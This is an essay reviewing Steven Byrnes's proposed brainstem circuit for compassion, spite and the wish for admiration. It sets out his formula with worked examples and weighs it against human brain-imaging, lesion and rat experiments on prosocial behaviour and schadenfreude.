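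A transient empathetic simulation is also much less than ordinary empathy, which often takes effort and at least a second or two. Byrnes thinks ordinary empathy happens when the simulated feeling is strong and lasting enough for the brainstem to adopt it as the person's own. The transient kind can lead to any reaction. For example, noticing that someone else is calm can make an angry person even angrier.

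### The compassion/spite circuit

So far, Ingrid's brainstem has a signal that Paul seems pleased, but nothing makes that signal rewarding. Byrnes adds a circuit that combines it with two other signals.

One signal is the friend/enemy parameter. When it is positive, you feel the other person is on your side. When it is slightly negative, you dislike them, and when it is extremely negative, you want to attack them immediately. The other signal is the jump in your arousal when you recognise the person, which reflects how much seems to be at stake. For example, Byrnes feels friendly towards both his neighbour and his boss, but he reacts more strongly to his boss's moods.

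He draws the circuit as a diagram and gives no equation. A simplified version in symbols, which is not his, would be:

r = c × a × f × p

Here c is 1 during the social attention reflex and 0 otherwise. The size of the jump in arousal is a, from 0 to 1. The friend/enemy parameter is f, from −1 for a bitter enemy to 1 for a close friend. The other person's apparent pleasure is p, which is negative if they seem to be suffering. The result, r, is the circuit's contribution to reward. With invented numbers, and c at 1 throughout, it works like this:

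| Situation | a | f | p | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A neighbour is pleased | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.12 |
| A boss is pleased | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| A boss is upset | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.8 | −0.36 |
| A rival is pleased | 0.5 | −0.6 | 0.8 | −0.24 |
| A rival is upset | 0.5 | −0.6 | −0.8 | 0.24 |

The boss counts three times as much as the neighbour, although both are friends to the same degree. The rival's misery is rewarding because multiplying two negative numbers gives a positive one, so a single rule can produce both compassion and spite.

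Byrnes doesn't think multiplication is quite right. He thinks very high arousal can be unpleasant by itself, as when someone feels overwhelmed, so meeting an intimidating boss could be punishing even if the boss is in a good mood. He also suspects arousal may amplify good and bad things of every kind, in which case *a* wouldn't be specific to this circuit.

A diagram of the whole process would have Ingrid's cortex at the top and her hypothalamus and brainstem at the bottom. Suppose Paul writes that his knee operation went well. The thought of Paul goes down through one predictor to the social attention reflex. The reflex sends one signal back up to the cortex, which turns her attention away from her own body, and another that opens a gate. The news also activates her concept of relief or pleasure, which goes down through a concept finder and the open gate to become p. Two more signals bring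 in her arousal and the friend/enemy parameter. The resulting reward goes back up to the learning parts of her brain.

There it has the same effects as any other reward. Because the concept "Paul is well" was active just before the reward, Ingrid comes to see Paul being well as good in itself. She can then plan for it, for example by finding him a good physiotherapist. The circuit's own signals also train further predictors, so the idea of Paul being happy next year can move her.

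Byrnes attributes most of the friend/enemy parameter to other circuits that he hasn't worked out. He suggests that it may shift towards "friend" when thinking about someone feels good. This need not be circular, because people can come to seem good for reasons unrelated to this circuit, such as feeding us when we are hungry. The milk and warmth that Atzil's team emphasise could therefore help determine whose feelings matter to a child, even if the reward for those feelings is inborn.

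The formula also shows how sympathy can fail. Someone who doesn't think about a suffering person, or sees them more as an object than a person, has a c of 0. Someone who thinks the person is unimportant has a low a. Hatred makes f negative, and a comforting belief that the person is fine raises p. Byrnes points out that a sufferer's friends have an incentive to do any of these things, because each removes an unpleasant feeling. He thinks people still pay attention partly because anxiety forces them to, because they want others to see them as compassionate, and because they have other drives, such as love.

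### Four kinds of reward

Byrnes sorts the circuit's rewards by whether the other person is a friend or an enemy, and by whether that person is thinking about you at the time:

| | They are not thinking about you | They are thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Sympathy Reward: you want your friends to be happy | Approval Reward: you want your friends to like and admire you |
| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude Reward: you want your enemies to suffer | Provocation Reward: you want to pick fights with your enemies |

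These are four groups of occasions on which reward occurs, not four circuits. The formula has no term for whether the other person is thinking about you, but it can still produce Approval Reward because someone who catches your attention is often looking at you or talking to you at that moment. Provocation Reward follows from the same rule with the sign reversed. If an enemy's annoyance is rewarding, and you mostly notice it when they are annoyed with you, then annoying them to their face becomes attractive.

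In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes suspects that separate groups of hypothalamic cells, rather than a single circuit, handle friends and enemies, though the groups may work in similar ways. He still thinks Sympathy and Approval Reward come from the same cells. If he is right, an animal could have compassion without spite. He has found no clear evidence on whether rats will go out of their way to harm a rat they dislike.

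### Where in the brain?

Some of the parts are familiar to neuroscientists, while others exist only in Byrnes's diagrams:

| Part | Where Byrnes would look | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Detectors for people | Superior colliculus for sight and inferior colliculus for sound, both in the brainstem | Good evidence for inherited visual detectors in general, but some dispute over methods and exact location |
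| Social attention reflex | Hypothalamus, possibly the medial preoptic area | Nobody has identified the cells |
| Short-term predictors | Amygdala, lateral septum and part of the nucleus accumbens | Good evidence that the amygdala learns to predict threats |
| Control of attention and learning | Cells that release acetylcholine or noradrenaline, perhaps also serotonin | Both chemicals named first affect attention and learning, but this particular switch is a guess |
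| Interoceptive concept finders | Medial prefrontal or cingulate cortex, the insula, or elsewhere | A guess |
| Arousal | Locus coeruleus, about 30,000 brainstem cells | Well established, with changes in activity within half a second |
| Friend/enemy parameter | Two groups of cells that inhibit each other, probably in the medial hypothalamus | Nobody has found them |

Byrnes is less confident in each successive step of his argument. He is sure of the detectors and the short-term predictors. He feels "pretty good" about attention and transient empathetic simulations, which he had been considering for only a year or two when he first published. He calls the compassion/spite circuit speculative and "oversimplified at best". The praise Asterisk published for his "remarkable synthesis" was for the division of the brain into a learner and a steerer, which could be correct even if this circuit doesn't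 exist.

Brains have arousal, attention and learned fear whether or not they have a gate that opens for other people's feelings, so evidence for these familiar parts isn't evidence for the whole proposal. The proposal's new claims are that the brain withdraws attention from the body when a person appears, stops certain predictors from learning at the same moment, and passes their output to a circuit that can reverse its sign. No experiment has yet shown all of these happening together.

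### Objections to the mechanism

One critic thought the account of attention would make people afraid of far too much. If a spider lands on an exercise bike in your basement, you attend to both, yet few people come away afraid of exercise bikes. Byrnes accepted that the predictor would learn something about the bike, but said it would also learn a little about the basement and the lighting. Each would be such weak evidence of danger that a different bike in a different room would have no noticeable effect. Seeing spiders on five bikes in five places would produce a real fear of bikes, and seeing many harmless bikes would remove it. This is plausible, and many learning systems behave this way, but it is hard to disprove an effect too small to notice.

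Another reader doubted that the thought "she is happy" has enough in common with being happy. The reader also worried that if it did, people could reward themselves all day by pretending that their friends were happy. Byrnes replied that people learn from their own experience which outward signs go with a feeling, and can then go from the signs back to the feeling. He said they can't just choose to believe that Sally is happy when they know she isn't, because what they know limits what they can think. But he declined to explain why *wishing* that Sally were happy wouldn't activate the same concepts, saying that the answer involved details of brain algorithms that he didn't want to discuss publicly, so others can't assess that part of his argument.

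The same reader suggested a simpler mechanism, in which the brainstem reads feelings directly from tiny facial expressions. Byrnes thinks this can't be the main explanation, since blind people seem to have normal social intuitions. He also argues that if these expressions regularly set off strong reactions, we would quickly learn to notice them, as we do with spiders and loud noises. He is more open to simple explanations for other animals, and grants that rats might help each other because a companion's happy squeak is rewarding, with no simulation involved.

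*Why Does Empathy Have an Off-Switch?* offers a closer rival, in which humans built their models of themselves from circuits that first evolved to model other apes. The brain therefore represents another person's emotions in the same place as its own, and empathy is on by default for anyone who seems similar. This resembles Millidge's view in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, with a switch added for enemies. In the formula, an off-switch reduces f to 0, so an enemy's suffering should leave us indifferent, whereas Byrnes's circuit makes f negative, so we should enjoy it. Schadenfreude is common enough to favour Byrnes here, unless it has a separate cause, such as relief that a dangerous person has become weaker.

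Mixed feelings are harder for Byrnes to explain. A commenter on *Social drives 1* pointed out that people envy their friends, admire their rivals and feel compassion for wounded enemy soldiers. Byrnes replied that the friend/enemy parameter belongs to the current thought and can flip within a second or two. Someone who says that Genghis Khan killed a terrible number of people but was a talented leader may regard him as an enemy for the first half of the sentence and a friend for the second. Byrnes no longer considers envy a social instinct, though *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* had used it to illustrate what a circuit that reads other people's feelings could do. He now argues that seeing Sally drink juice reminds you of the juice you can't have, and that you would be just as frustrated if the shops had run out.

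The commenter found these answers sensible but felt that Byrnes was "adding more gears", and proposed a test. Experimenters would show people prompts that rapidly alternated between a rival's admirable and blameworthy traits, while recording activity in the muscles used for smiling and frowning. If the parameter can't be positive and negative at once, the two sets of muscles should activate at different times. Byrnes was unconvinced because a smile and a frown might come so close together that they looked simultaneous, or a third expression might resemble a mixture of the two. He expects that almost any psychological experiment of this kind would be easy to explain whatever the result.

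The theory's most serious weakness is that if f can change from one thought to the next and nobody can measure it, some version of f can be found afterwards to fit nearly any reaction to another person's feelings. Byrnes acknowledges the danger of "post-hoc storytelling" and thinks he is good at avoiding it. He also says he rarely has two plausible hypotheses to compare, since it is hard enough to find one that fits everything known about brains, evolution and everyday life, but a theory that fits all of that can still be wrong.

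The 2026 version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* makes the argument clearer but doesn't settle these objections. It corrects the account of when predictors learn, and the idea of an interoceptive concept finder makes it much easier to see how one person's feelings could stand in for another's. The formula's four terms work as they did in 2024. Byrnes also became less sure where to look for the social attention reflex. He had favoured the middle of the hypothalamus and now slightly favours the sides, though he says he is guessing.

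The best tests would use animals. Byrnes suggests finding the cells that detect faces, or their equivalent in another species, tracing where their signals go, and checking each destination for the social attention reflex. He also hopes for a connectome, a complete map of a brain's connections, which he thinks researchers could produce for a mouse within years. Once researchers had found candidate cells for the friend/enemy parameter, they could try to switch it from friend to enemy while an animal watched a companion being fed. If the circuit exists in that species, watching the companion eat should change from rewarding to punishing, while the animal's own food should remain as rewarding as before.

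## Do other people's joys and pains act as rewards?

Nobody has found the friend/enemy cells that Byrnes's circuit needs, but his theory and several of its rivals share the broader idea that other people's welfare affects our own reward. Experimenters can test this idea without knowing which circuit is responsible. If it is right, people should learn which actions benefit others and should give something up to perform them. If Byrnes is also right about enemies, a disliked person's pain should act as a reward.

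### Learning on a stranger's behalf

Lockwood, Apps and colleagues (2016), in *Neurocomputational mechanisms of prosocial learning and links to empathy*, scanned people's brains while they chose between symbols, some of which gave rewards more often than others. Depending on the round, the reward went to the participant, to another person or to nobody. People learned which symbols were good for the other person, though more slowly than for themselves. Activity in the subgenual anterior cingulate cortex, an area deep in the front of the brain near the midline, followed the prediction error only when the reward was for the other person. More empathic people learned faster for others.

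This looks like the usual prediction error, r − V, with somebody else's winnings as r. But people can also learn to predict things they don't care about. Ingrid could learn which of two buses Paul usually takes without caring which. The important comparison is therefore with the rounds in which nobody wins, because participants can still learn which symbol produces points.

In *Ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions disrupt learning to reward others*, Gueguen, Cutler and colleagues (2025) gave the same task to 124 healthy people. One symbol in each pair produced 100 points 75% of the time, and the other 25%. Beforehand, each participant waved a gloved hand from behind a door at the other player, who was really a researcher. The experimenters told participants that this player wouldn't know about any bonus, so they had no reason to hope for thanks.

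The healthy people chose the better symbol more often for themselves than for nobody, but no more often for the stranger than for nobody. They seemed to learn slightly faster from a win for the stranger than from a win for nobody, but this difference was less than half the difference between winning for themselves and winning for nobody. A stranger's small winnings may therefore add only a little to the satisfaction of being right.

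Experiments that offer a few pounds to a stranger may understate how much we care about other people. People seem to learn particularly well when their choices protect somebody else from pain. But they appear to think less hard when they decide for others. *Deciding for others diminishes model-based decision-making but depends on individual prosociality* (2026) found that participants planned less when deciding for someone else, and that the size of the reduction depended on how prosocial they were. Planning takes effort, so we would expect this if people treated others' rewards as smaller versions of their own.

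### Working for a stranger

Giving up something for another person is better evidence of caring than learning what benefits them. In *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation*, Lockwood, Cutler and colleagues (2024) let people either rest for one credit or earn two to ten credits by squeezing a handle at 30% to 70% of their maximum grip for at least a second. On half the trials, the credits became money for an anonymous stranger. People worked harder for themselves, but they also worked for the stranger, more often when the payment was larger.

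The study included 25 patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the front of the brain that helps to weigh costs and benefits. These patients earned about 27% fewer credits for the stranger than 40 healthy people did, and about 24% fewer than 15 patients with damage elsewhere. They earned about as much for themselves as the other two groups did. Scans show only that an area is active during helping, whereas this result suggests that people need the area to help as much as they normally would.

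But the area can't simply be the source of concern for others. Damage near the midline made patients less helpful, while damage further to the side made them relatively more helpful. The patients were also less sensitive to effort in general. They turned down more of the easy offers than healthy people did, but accepted about as many of the hardest ones.

Gueguen's team also tested 28 patients with ventromedial damage. When playing for the stranger, they chose the better symbol only 57% of the time, which was not clearly better than guessing and was worse than when they played for nobody. Damage to the subgenual cingulate, the area that had stood out in the 2016 scans, was associated with slower learning from a stranger's wins. These patients rated their own empathy about as highly as everyone else did. People usually do better when playing for themselves than for nobody, but the patients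 did not, so the damage affected more than social learning.

Byrnes guessed that the concept finders, which are supposed to signal to the brainstem how someone feels, might be in the medial prefrontal or cingulate cortex. If so, damage there should weaken the reward from other people's gains while leaving the reward from food or money mostly intact, as happened in the effort experiment. But we would expect much the same result if the cortex merely stored a learned value for helping, as Atzil's team might say.

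An experiment on monkeys comes closer to separating reward from stored value. *Anterior cingulate cortex* (Lockwood, O'Nell and Apps, 2020) discusses work by Basile and colleagues, who removed this brain region from monkeys. The monkeys could no longer learn new ways to benefit another monkey, but they kept using the ones they already knew. This could be because the anterior cingulate helps supply the reward while other areas store the values learned from it. If so, the old habits should slowly fade after the operation, because nothing is left to maintain them. If they never fade, either the reward has another source or learned kindness can survive without it.

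### When the person in pain is disliked

Singer, Seymour and colleagues (2006), in *Empathic neural responses are modulated by the perceived fairness of others*, first gave 32 volunteers a reason to like one stranger and dislike another. The volunteers could send money to two players, who were really actors, and the experimenters tripled whatever the volunteers sent. One actor returned a generous share, while the other returned very little. Afterwards, each volunteer lay in a scanner with an actor on either side and saw coloured arrows that showed whose hand was about to receive a painful shock.

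When the fair player was in pain, areas of the volunteers' brains that responded to their own pain also became active. In the 16 women, these areas responded nearly as strongly to the unfair player's pain. In the 16 men, they did not respond to it, and the nucleus accumbens was more active when the unfair player was in pain than when the fair player was. This difference was larger in men who said they wanted revenge.

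This is probably the best-known evidence that dislike can reverse the reward, but it comes from only 16 men. Singer and colleagues used a lenient statistical threshold in areas they had chosen in advance, and asked for further experiments to confirm the difference between the sexes. They suggested the result might have been different if the punishment had been financial or psychological.

The comparison is also ambiguous. If activity in the accumbens rises by 0.3 when the unfair player is hurt and doesn't change when the fair player is hurt, the difference is 0.3, and the men seem to be enjoying the unfair player's suffering. But the difference is also 0.3 if activity falls by 0.3 when the fair player is hurt and doesn't change when the unfair player is hurt. In that case, dislike would have removed the men's sympathy for the unfair player without making that player's pain rewarding.

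Even if the men did enjoy it, they may have been enjoying justice. Zoh, Chang and Crockett (2021) point out in *The prefrontal cortex and (uniquely) human cooperation* that people will pay to punish someone who has wronged a third party. A fairer test of spite would use an opponent who has done nothing wrong.

Sports rivals come close to this. In *Us Versus Them*, Cikara, Botvinick and Fiske (2011) scanned 18 fans of the Boston Red Sox or New York Yankees, 15 of them men. Participants had to love their own team and hate the other. They watched simple animations of a ball being hit and rated how each play made them feel. They enjoyed their rivals' failures even when the rivals were playing the Baltimore Orioles instead of the fans' own team.

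Plays that were good for the fans' own team activated the lower striatum, but the evidence for pure schadenfreude was much weaker. When the rivals failed against the Orioles, the researchers found no significant activity in a search of the whole brain. The effect appeared only when they looked specifically at the right lower striatum, where they had expected it. Nobody in the animations was suffering, and fans may enjoy a rival's loss for selfish reasons because it can help their own team in the league, although the researchers had stressed that no single play would decide a game or the standings.

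Two weeks later, the fans rated how likely they were to heckle, shove or hit a supporter of the rival team. Those with a stronger response in the striatum reported being more willing to harm rival fans than Orioles fans, with a correlation of 0.44. This was significant in a one-tailed test, which counts only correlations in the expected direction, but would have narrowly missed significance in the usual two-tailed test. The fans' pleasure ratings gave a correlation of 0.37, so there is little reason to think the scan predicted aggression better than the ratings did.

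An experiment by Hein and colleagues did involve real pain. According to *The influence of group membership on the neural correlates involved in empathy*, people watching a member of another sports team in pain showed activity in the right lower striatum. When a teammate was in pain, they responded more in the left anterior insula, and those with the strongest response there were more willing to take on some of the pain themselves.

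There is decent evidence that dislike reduces empathy, at least in men and committed fans. The evidence that it makes the disliked person's pain rewarding is weaker. One important strength is that Singer and Cikara established whom each person liked before measuring any response, so they couldn't choose a value of the friend/enemy parameter afterwards to fit the results.

### Why do rats help each other?

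Wanting an experimenter's approval may explain some human generosity, but it can't explain why rats help. Rats can't report their motives, though, and each of the main experiments has a simpler explanation than empathy.

Cristina Márquez and colleagues (2015) let rats choose between two arms of a maze. A rat got the same food in either arm, but one choice also fed a partner next door. Rats came to prefer the choice that fed them both, provided that the partner could show which side it wanted by trying to reach the food there. Empathy could explain this, since an empathetic rat would need to see what its partner wanted. But a rat that likes to go where its companion is heading would behave the same way, and so might a rat that finds the squeaks of a well-fed companion rewarding. Because the rats gave up no food by helping, even a slight attraction of either kind could have produced the preference.

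Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal, Jean Decety and Peggy Mason (2011) trapped a rat in a narrow tube that its cagemate could open from outside. The free rats learned to open it, but didn't open tubes that were empty or held an object. When a second tube contained chocolate, they opened both and usually left some of the chocolate for the other rat. They still opened the door when the other rat came out into a separate space, which is evidence against the explanation that they just wanted company. But Alan Silberberg and colleagues (2014) concluded from their own version of the experiment that a desire for contact could explain the rescues. A rat that has learned to open the door for company may also keep opening it for a while after this stops bringing company.

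Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues found in 2014 that rats would free trapped strangers of their own strain but not of an unfamiliar one. After living with just one rat of the other strain, they freed strangers of that strain too. Rats raised from birth among another strain later helped strangers of that strain but not of their own. Rats therefore seem to learn whom to help and then extend this to similar animals. In Byrnes's terms, early care could set the friend/enemy parameter, though the rats may only have learned whose company to enjoy.

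A wish for company can't explain the results of *Harm to Others Acts as a Negative Reinforcer in Rats* (Hernandez-Lallement, Attah and colleagues, 2020). Rats could press either of two levers for a sugar pellet. Once a rat had shown which lever it preferred, pressing that lever also shocked a rat in the next compartment. Of 24 rats, 9 switched away from it significantly, using it 25% to 80% less. Only 1 of 14 rats switched when neither lever caused a shock, and none of 8 did when the shocks came at times unrelated to the lever presses.

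The victims froze and squeaked about as much in that last group, so the rats weren't switching merely because a neighbour was distressed. They had learned that their own action caused something bad, though the bad thing could still have been the squeak itself. Every rat in these groups had earlier received four shocks in the compartment where the victim later sat, and being shocked beforehand made rats avoid harming others more strongly. A rat that had squeaked in pain there might have learned to treat squeaks from that compartment as a warning of its own pain.

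In principle, researchers could distinguish these explanations over time, because rats should stop responding to a warning that proves false. But the rats made only 60 free choices over three days. Those that switched caused few shocks afterward, so they had little chance to learn that the squeals didn't signal danger to themselves.

The researchers also estimated roughly how much food rats would give up to spare another rat a shock. Rats avoided the harmful lever when it gave two pellets and the harmless one gave one, but not when it gave three. If each pellet is worth the same, avoiding the shock was worth between one and two pellets to them. According to *Exploring rodent prosociality*, a review, Hess and colleagues later made rats choose between food with a shock to another rat and no food at all. Female rats tended to give more shocks than males in that experiment, although Hernandez-Lallement's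 team had found no difference between the sexes.

Temporarily silencing the anterior cingulate cortex reduced the rats' reluctance to cause harm without making their behaviour less flexible. Some cells in this area respond both when a rat is in pain and when it sees another rat in pain. Millidge and Byrnes both rely on this kind of overlap, but a squeal that had become a warning could activate the same cells. Christian Keysers, one of the senior researchers, said in a statement republished by Neuroscience News that the team doesn't know whether the rats' motives were selfish or altruistic.

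### Psychopathy and arousal

Psychopathy, a condition marked by callousness and a lack of remorse, should provide a test of Byrnes's idea that arousal acts as a multiplier. If people with psychopathy have little bodily arousal when they notice someone else, that person's suffering should barely affect them.

James Blair and colleagues (1997) found some support for this. They measured how much prisoners' skin sweated, a common measure of arousal, while the prisoners looked at pictures. Those with psychopathy responded less than other prisoners to pictures of people in distress, but about as much to threatening pictures. This suggests their arousal wasn't low in general, though the theory requires only a weak response to people. But indifference could cause the weak response, since someone who doesn't care about a crying stranger has no reason to sweat.

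Later evidence is mixed. Peter de Looff and colleagues (2022) analysed about a hundred studies of heart rate, sweating and similar measures in people with severe antisocial behaviour. The effects tended to be largest for psychopathy and for the most violent offenders, but they varied greatly with the task and went in both directions.

Other experiments suggest that the problem is attention. Joseph Newman and colleagues (2010) found that prisoners with psychopathy showed normal fear when their task made them concentrate on the threat, but too little when the task directed their attention elsewhere. Harma Meffert and colleagues (2013) showed offenders with psychopathy films of hands touching, some lovingly and some painfully. The offenders' brains responded less than other people's, but the difference shrank when the researchers asked them to try to feel what the people in the films were feeling.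 *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?* (2026) separates the ability to empathise from the motivation to do so, and these offenders seem to have had more ability than they normally used. In the simplified formula for Byrnes's circuit, that would mean c was often 0, whatever the value of a.

The formula also predicts that people with low arousal should be less spiteful as well as less kind. If a falls to a fifth of its usual value, both sympathy for a friend and pleasure at an enemy's misery fall to a fifth. Samantha James and colleagues (2014) found instead that people with more psychopathic traits reported more schadenfreude. Perhaps such people regard more people as enemies, which would make f negative more often. They may also enjoy the excitement or the sense of power, neither of which depends on this circuit. Psychopathy is compatible with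 arousal being a multiplier but so far provides little evidence for it.

Ordinary compassion may be better evidence, since people often feel more for one identifiable victim than for thousands of anonymous ones. The formula has no term for the number of people suffering. A death toll may produce hardly any of the arousal that a single face can. Byrnes's own explanation is that reading about a distant earthquake is several steps removed from the situations that trigger the inherited reward.

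### Can one variable cover friends and enemies?

Even if the reward does change sign, a single friend/enemy parameter fits some common feelings badly.

Suppose a close friend of Ingrid's, also a translator, wins a prize that Ingrid wanted. With a and f both at 0.8 and the friend's pleasure at 0.9, the formula gives Ingrid a reward of about 0.58. She should be delighted, but she may feel envy. Abraham Tesser and colleagues (1988) argued that closeness makes this worse, because being outperformed at something we care about threatens our self-esteem more when the other person is close to us.

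If envy is only frustration, as Byrnes now thinks, and Ingrid's is worth −0.7, her total is about −0.12, even though she is still fond of her friend. This is a good answer because it lets her feel both frustration and fondness without changing f. It also predicts that her frustration would hurt just as much if the judges had cancelled the prize. If losing to a friend hurts more than a cancellation, and more than losing to a stranger, comparison with the friend must add to the pain. One could instead make f depend on how the other person affects our status, so that a friend's success briefly makes her a threat, but then f would no longer measure friendship.

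Sympathy for a wounded enemy is harder to explain by adding rewards, because the circuit should make the enemy's pain feel good. In the Red Cross survey *People on War*, 63% of respondents in Afghanistan said they would help a wounded enemy fighter who had killed someone close to them, and 33% said they wouldn't. Byrnes suggests that people partly choose which aspects of an enemy to attend to, and that some take pride in being compassionate and others in being vicious. People may notice that a bleeding man is in pain before they think of him as an enemy. The survey also didn't ask what people would feel. Someone could be glad that the fighter was suffering and still bandage him out of duty.

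Admiration for a rival raises a similar problem. Ingrid may hope that a competitor's next book fails and still study his sentences with respect. Byrnes proposes rapid switching to explain this, but the brain may instead track how capable someone is separately from whose side they are on. We make both judgements about colleagues all the time, and neither determines the other. This explanation would require another variable, but researchers could measure it separately, for example by asking people whose advice they would take and whose failure they would enjoy.

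Warm gratitude is easy to explain, because someone who helps us starts to seem like a friend, so we want them to be happy. But a favour can also make us feel indebted. A replication of a 2006 study by Jo-Ann Tsang found that people felt more grateful to a helper with kind intentions than to one with selfish intentions, but equally indebted to both. If both feelings came from seeing the helper as a friend, kind intentions should have increased both.

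Byrnes suggests that indebtedness may partly be the pain of imagining a helper's annoyance. He once lost sleep after someone important to him wasted a lot of time helping him, and the thought that this person might secretly regret it hurt most. If so, selfish help should make us feel more indebted, because a selfish helper is more likely to resent not being repaid. One possible reply is that a selfish helper also seems less like a friend, so their annoyance matters less. But for the replication to find no difference, these two effects would have to cancel out almost exactly. A separate innate dislike of owing people would explain the result more simply, but it would add another drive to the theory.

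## Why do people want to be admired by those they respect?

If Ingrid only wanted Paul to be happy, she would be glad whenever he enjoyed something. She is a little glad when he tells her about a good lunch, but his pleasure in her chapter kept her happy for a week. An obvious explanation is that people inherit a separate drive to be admired, with its own trigger and its own cells in the hypothalamus.

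Byrnes used to believe that the compassion/spite circuit was enough to explain why people want to be admired, as he argues in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*. The circuit rewards Ingrid when a friend seems to feel good about anything. But it responds most when the friend is thinking about her, so she learns to want her friends to feel good about her in particular.

### What happens when Paul looks up

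Suppose Ingrid hands Paul a page, and he reads it, looks up and smiles at her. Byrnes thinks the human brainstem has an inherited detector for eye contact. This detector triggers Ingrid's social attention reflex. As with the news about his knee, a signal that Paul seems pleased then gets through to the circuit, and because he is a friend, it produces a reward. His gaze also raises her arousal, which makes the reward larger. She is thinking at that moment that Paul is pleased with her page, and this thought gains value.

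No part of the circuit detects admiration, but when Paul looks Ingrid in the eye, his attention has just turned to her, so the circuit picks up his feelings at a moment when they are probably about her. By contrast, the footsteps or the voice she hears in the next room may come from somebody who doesn't know she exists.

Eye contact is the clearest trigger for this reflex, but Byrnes thinks people react similarly when a face turns towards them, even one wearing sunglasses, or when someone walks up and says "hey". He expects that detectors for another animal's attention evolved very long ago, because a mouse that a fox has just noticed should stop hiding and run. He thinks the reflex may fire once a second or more during a conversation.

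A reader asked how the brainstem, which can't process language, could detect that a person is being spoken to. Byrnes replied that the brainstem already reacts to loud, high or nearby sounds, and to waves and pokes, because such reactions helped animals notice predators and prey. People learn from experience which of these will get someone's attention. A learned predictor can also come to react to the sound of one's own name.

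Under the simple learning rule, the frequency of these moments, which Byrnes stresses, wouldn't be enough to make people value admiration more than a friend's other pleasures. Suppose Paul's pleasure gives Ingrid a reward of 0.3 whatever its cause, and she is the cause nine times out of ten. The thoughts "Paul is pleased with me" and "Paul is pleased about something else" would both end up with a value of 0.3, though the rarer one would take longer to get there. For an adult to care much more about admiration, the rewards have to differ. Arousal (a) multiplies the reward in the simplified formula, so if Paul's gaze triples Ingrid's arousal, it triples the reward too, and that difference lasts. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether other people's attention raises arousal.

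### Does attention raise arousal?

People seem to respond more to a direct gaze when they believe the other person can see them. In *Autonomic and facial electromyographic responses to watching eyes*, Chen, Helminen and colleagues (2024) measured sweating and heart rate while participants looked at someone who was looking straight at them or away. A direct gaze produced a larger response only when participants felt the person was watching them. Gaze direction made no difference when they believed the person couldn't see them or when they were watching a recording. Eye tracking showed that they looked at the person in much the same way each time.

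This fits Byrnes's claim that arousal rises when someone is attending to you, but it's harder to explain with an inherited detector that works by sight, which should respond to a pair of eyes whether or not their owner can see. *Affective Eye Contact*, a 2018 review, cites a similar experiment with a supposed one-way mirror as evidence that the response depends on perceiving someone's attention. Byrnes can say that learned predictors adjust the response, but then learning plays a larger role than his café-style examples suggest.

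People also respond to eye contact between others, but less strongly than to eye contact with themselves. In *Spectator to a Meeting of Minds* (2026), participants' skin response was 0.064 on the study's scale when someone made eye contact with them and 0.041 when that person's gaze was averted. When participants watched two other people, the corresponding figures were 0.043 and 0.033. Eye contact therefore raised the response more than twice as much when the participant received it, which is roughly what Byrnes's argument requires. Jarick and Bencic (2019), in *Eye Contact Is a Two-Way Street*, found that arousal in pairs of people was highest when both could see and be seen, but only if nothing obscured their eyes. Sunglasses may therefore weaken the effect more than Byrnes implies.

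Nobody was looking at Ingrid when she got the email. Byrnes's explanation is that years of conversations have trained predictors on the circuit's signals, and these predictors now respond to the mere idea that Paul is pleased with her.

### The trouble with being laughed at

The circuit responds to another person's pleasure, and people can take pleasure in someone they despise. Suppose Ingrid's friend Paul looks at her and laughs at a glaring mistake in her translation. His attention is on her and he is enjoying himself, so the circuit should reward her, but most people in her position would be mortified.

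Byrnes could reply that when someone laughs at Ingrid, he briefly feels like an enemy to her, which turns the friend/enemy parameter (f) negative and the reward into a punishment. Affectionate teasing would leave f positive, which fits the fact that it can be pleasant. This reply is reasonable, but it again relies on f changing at just the right moment. Pity is easier to explain. A friend who pities Ingrid feels bad while thinking about her, so his pity should hurt, as pity often does.

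### Whose admiration counts?

In *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, Byrnes proposed that another person's admiration is rewarding in proportion to how much you like or admire them. He now thinks the reward is proportional to how important and high-stakes your interactions with them feel, as measured by your arousal, though it still matters whether you see them as a friend.

Ingrid's feelings about Paul can't separate these answers, because she admires him and his opinion feels important. But suppose she also gets praise from a publishing director who controls her contracts and whose taste she thinks little of, and from a retired teacher whom she reveres and who can do nothing for her. Let L be her admiration for the person. With p again for the other person's apparent pleasure, a simple form of the older answer makes the reward L × p, and the newer one makes it a × f × p. With f at 0.5 and p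 at 0.8 for both people, the results are:

| Who praises Ingrid | L | a | Reward if admiration matters | Reward if stakes matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The director | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| The teacher | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.08 |

Byrnes thinks the stakes version fits everyday life better. He would react strongly to the approval of a boss he only mildly admired. He also describes his nine-year-old son, who craved his parents' admiration but barely noticed when a four-year-old idolised him. His son's example fits both versions, since the boy presumably admires his parents and they also have great power over his life.

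Byrnes suspects that people innately react with arousal to anyone tall, because a tall person might win a fight. If so, the stakes version has the odd implication that a compliment from a tall colleague should be more rewarding than the same compliment from a short one.

The two versions also overlap more than the table suggests. Byrnes points out that admiring someone raises the stakes, because they can crush your self-esteem or cut you off from company you enjoy. If Ingrid's heart races when the old teacher calls, then a is well above 0.2, and her delight at the teacher's praise is not evidence against the stakes version.

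### An experiment to separate them

To test the two versions, experimenters could give each participant four evaluators. Two would have shown skill at the participant's craft and two would be mediocre. One evaluator in each pair would control a large bonus. The experimenters would first measure the participant's arousal on meeting each evaluator and ask how much the participant admired that evaluator. The evaluators would need to be equally friendly and give praise equally often, because people may value rare praise more.

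The powerful evaluators would then make an irrevocable decision about the bonus before seeing the participant's final piece of work, because otherwise people might work hard for their approval simply to get the money. The experiment would measure how much unpaid effort each participant put into the final piece for each evaluator. If admiration matters, people should work hardest for the skilled evaluators, whether or not they have power. If stakes matter, effort should rise with arousal, even when the evaluator causing it is powerful but mediocre.

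Settling the bonus early might also remove the arousal, so the experimenters would have to measure arousal again. They could then vary it in another way, for example by having some evaluators give their verdicts face to face and others by letter. The admiration version does not predict that this would make a difference.

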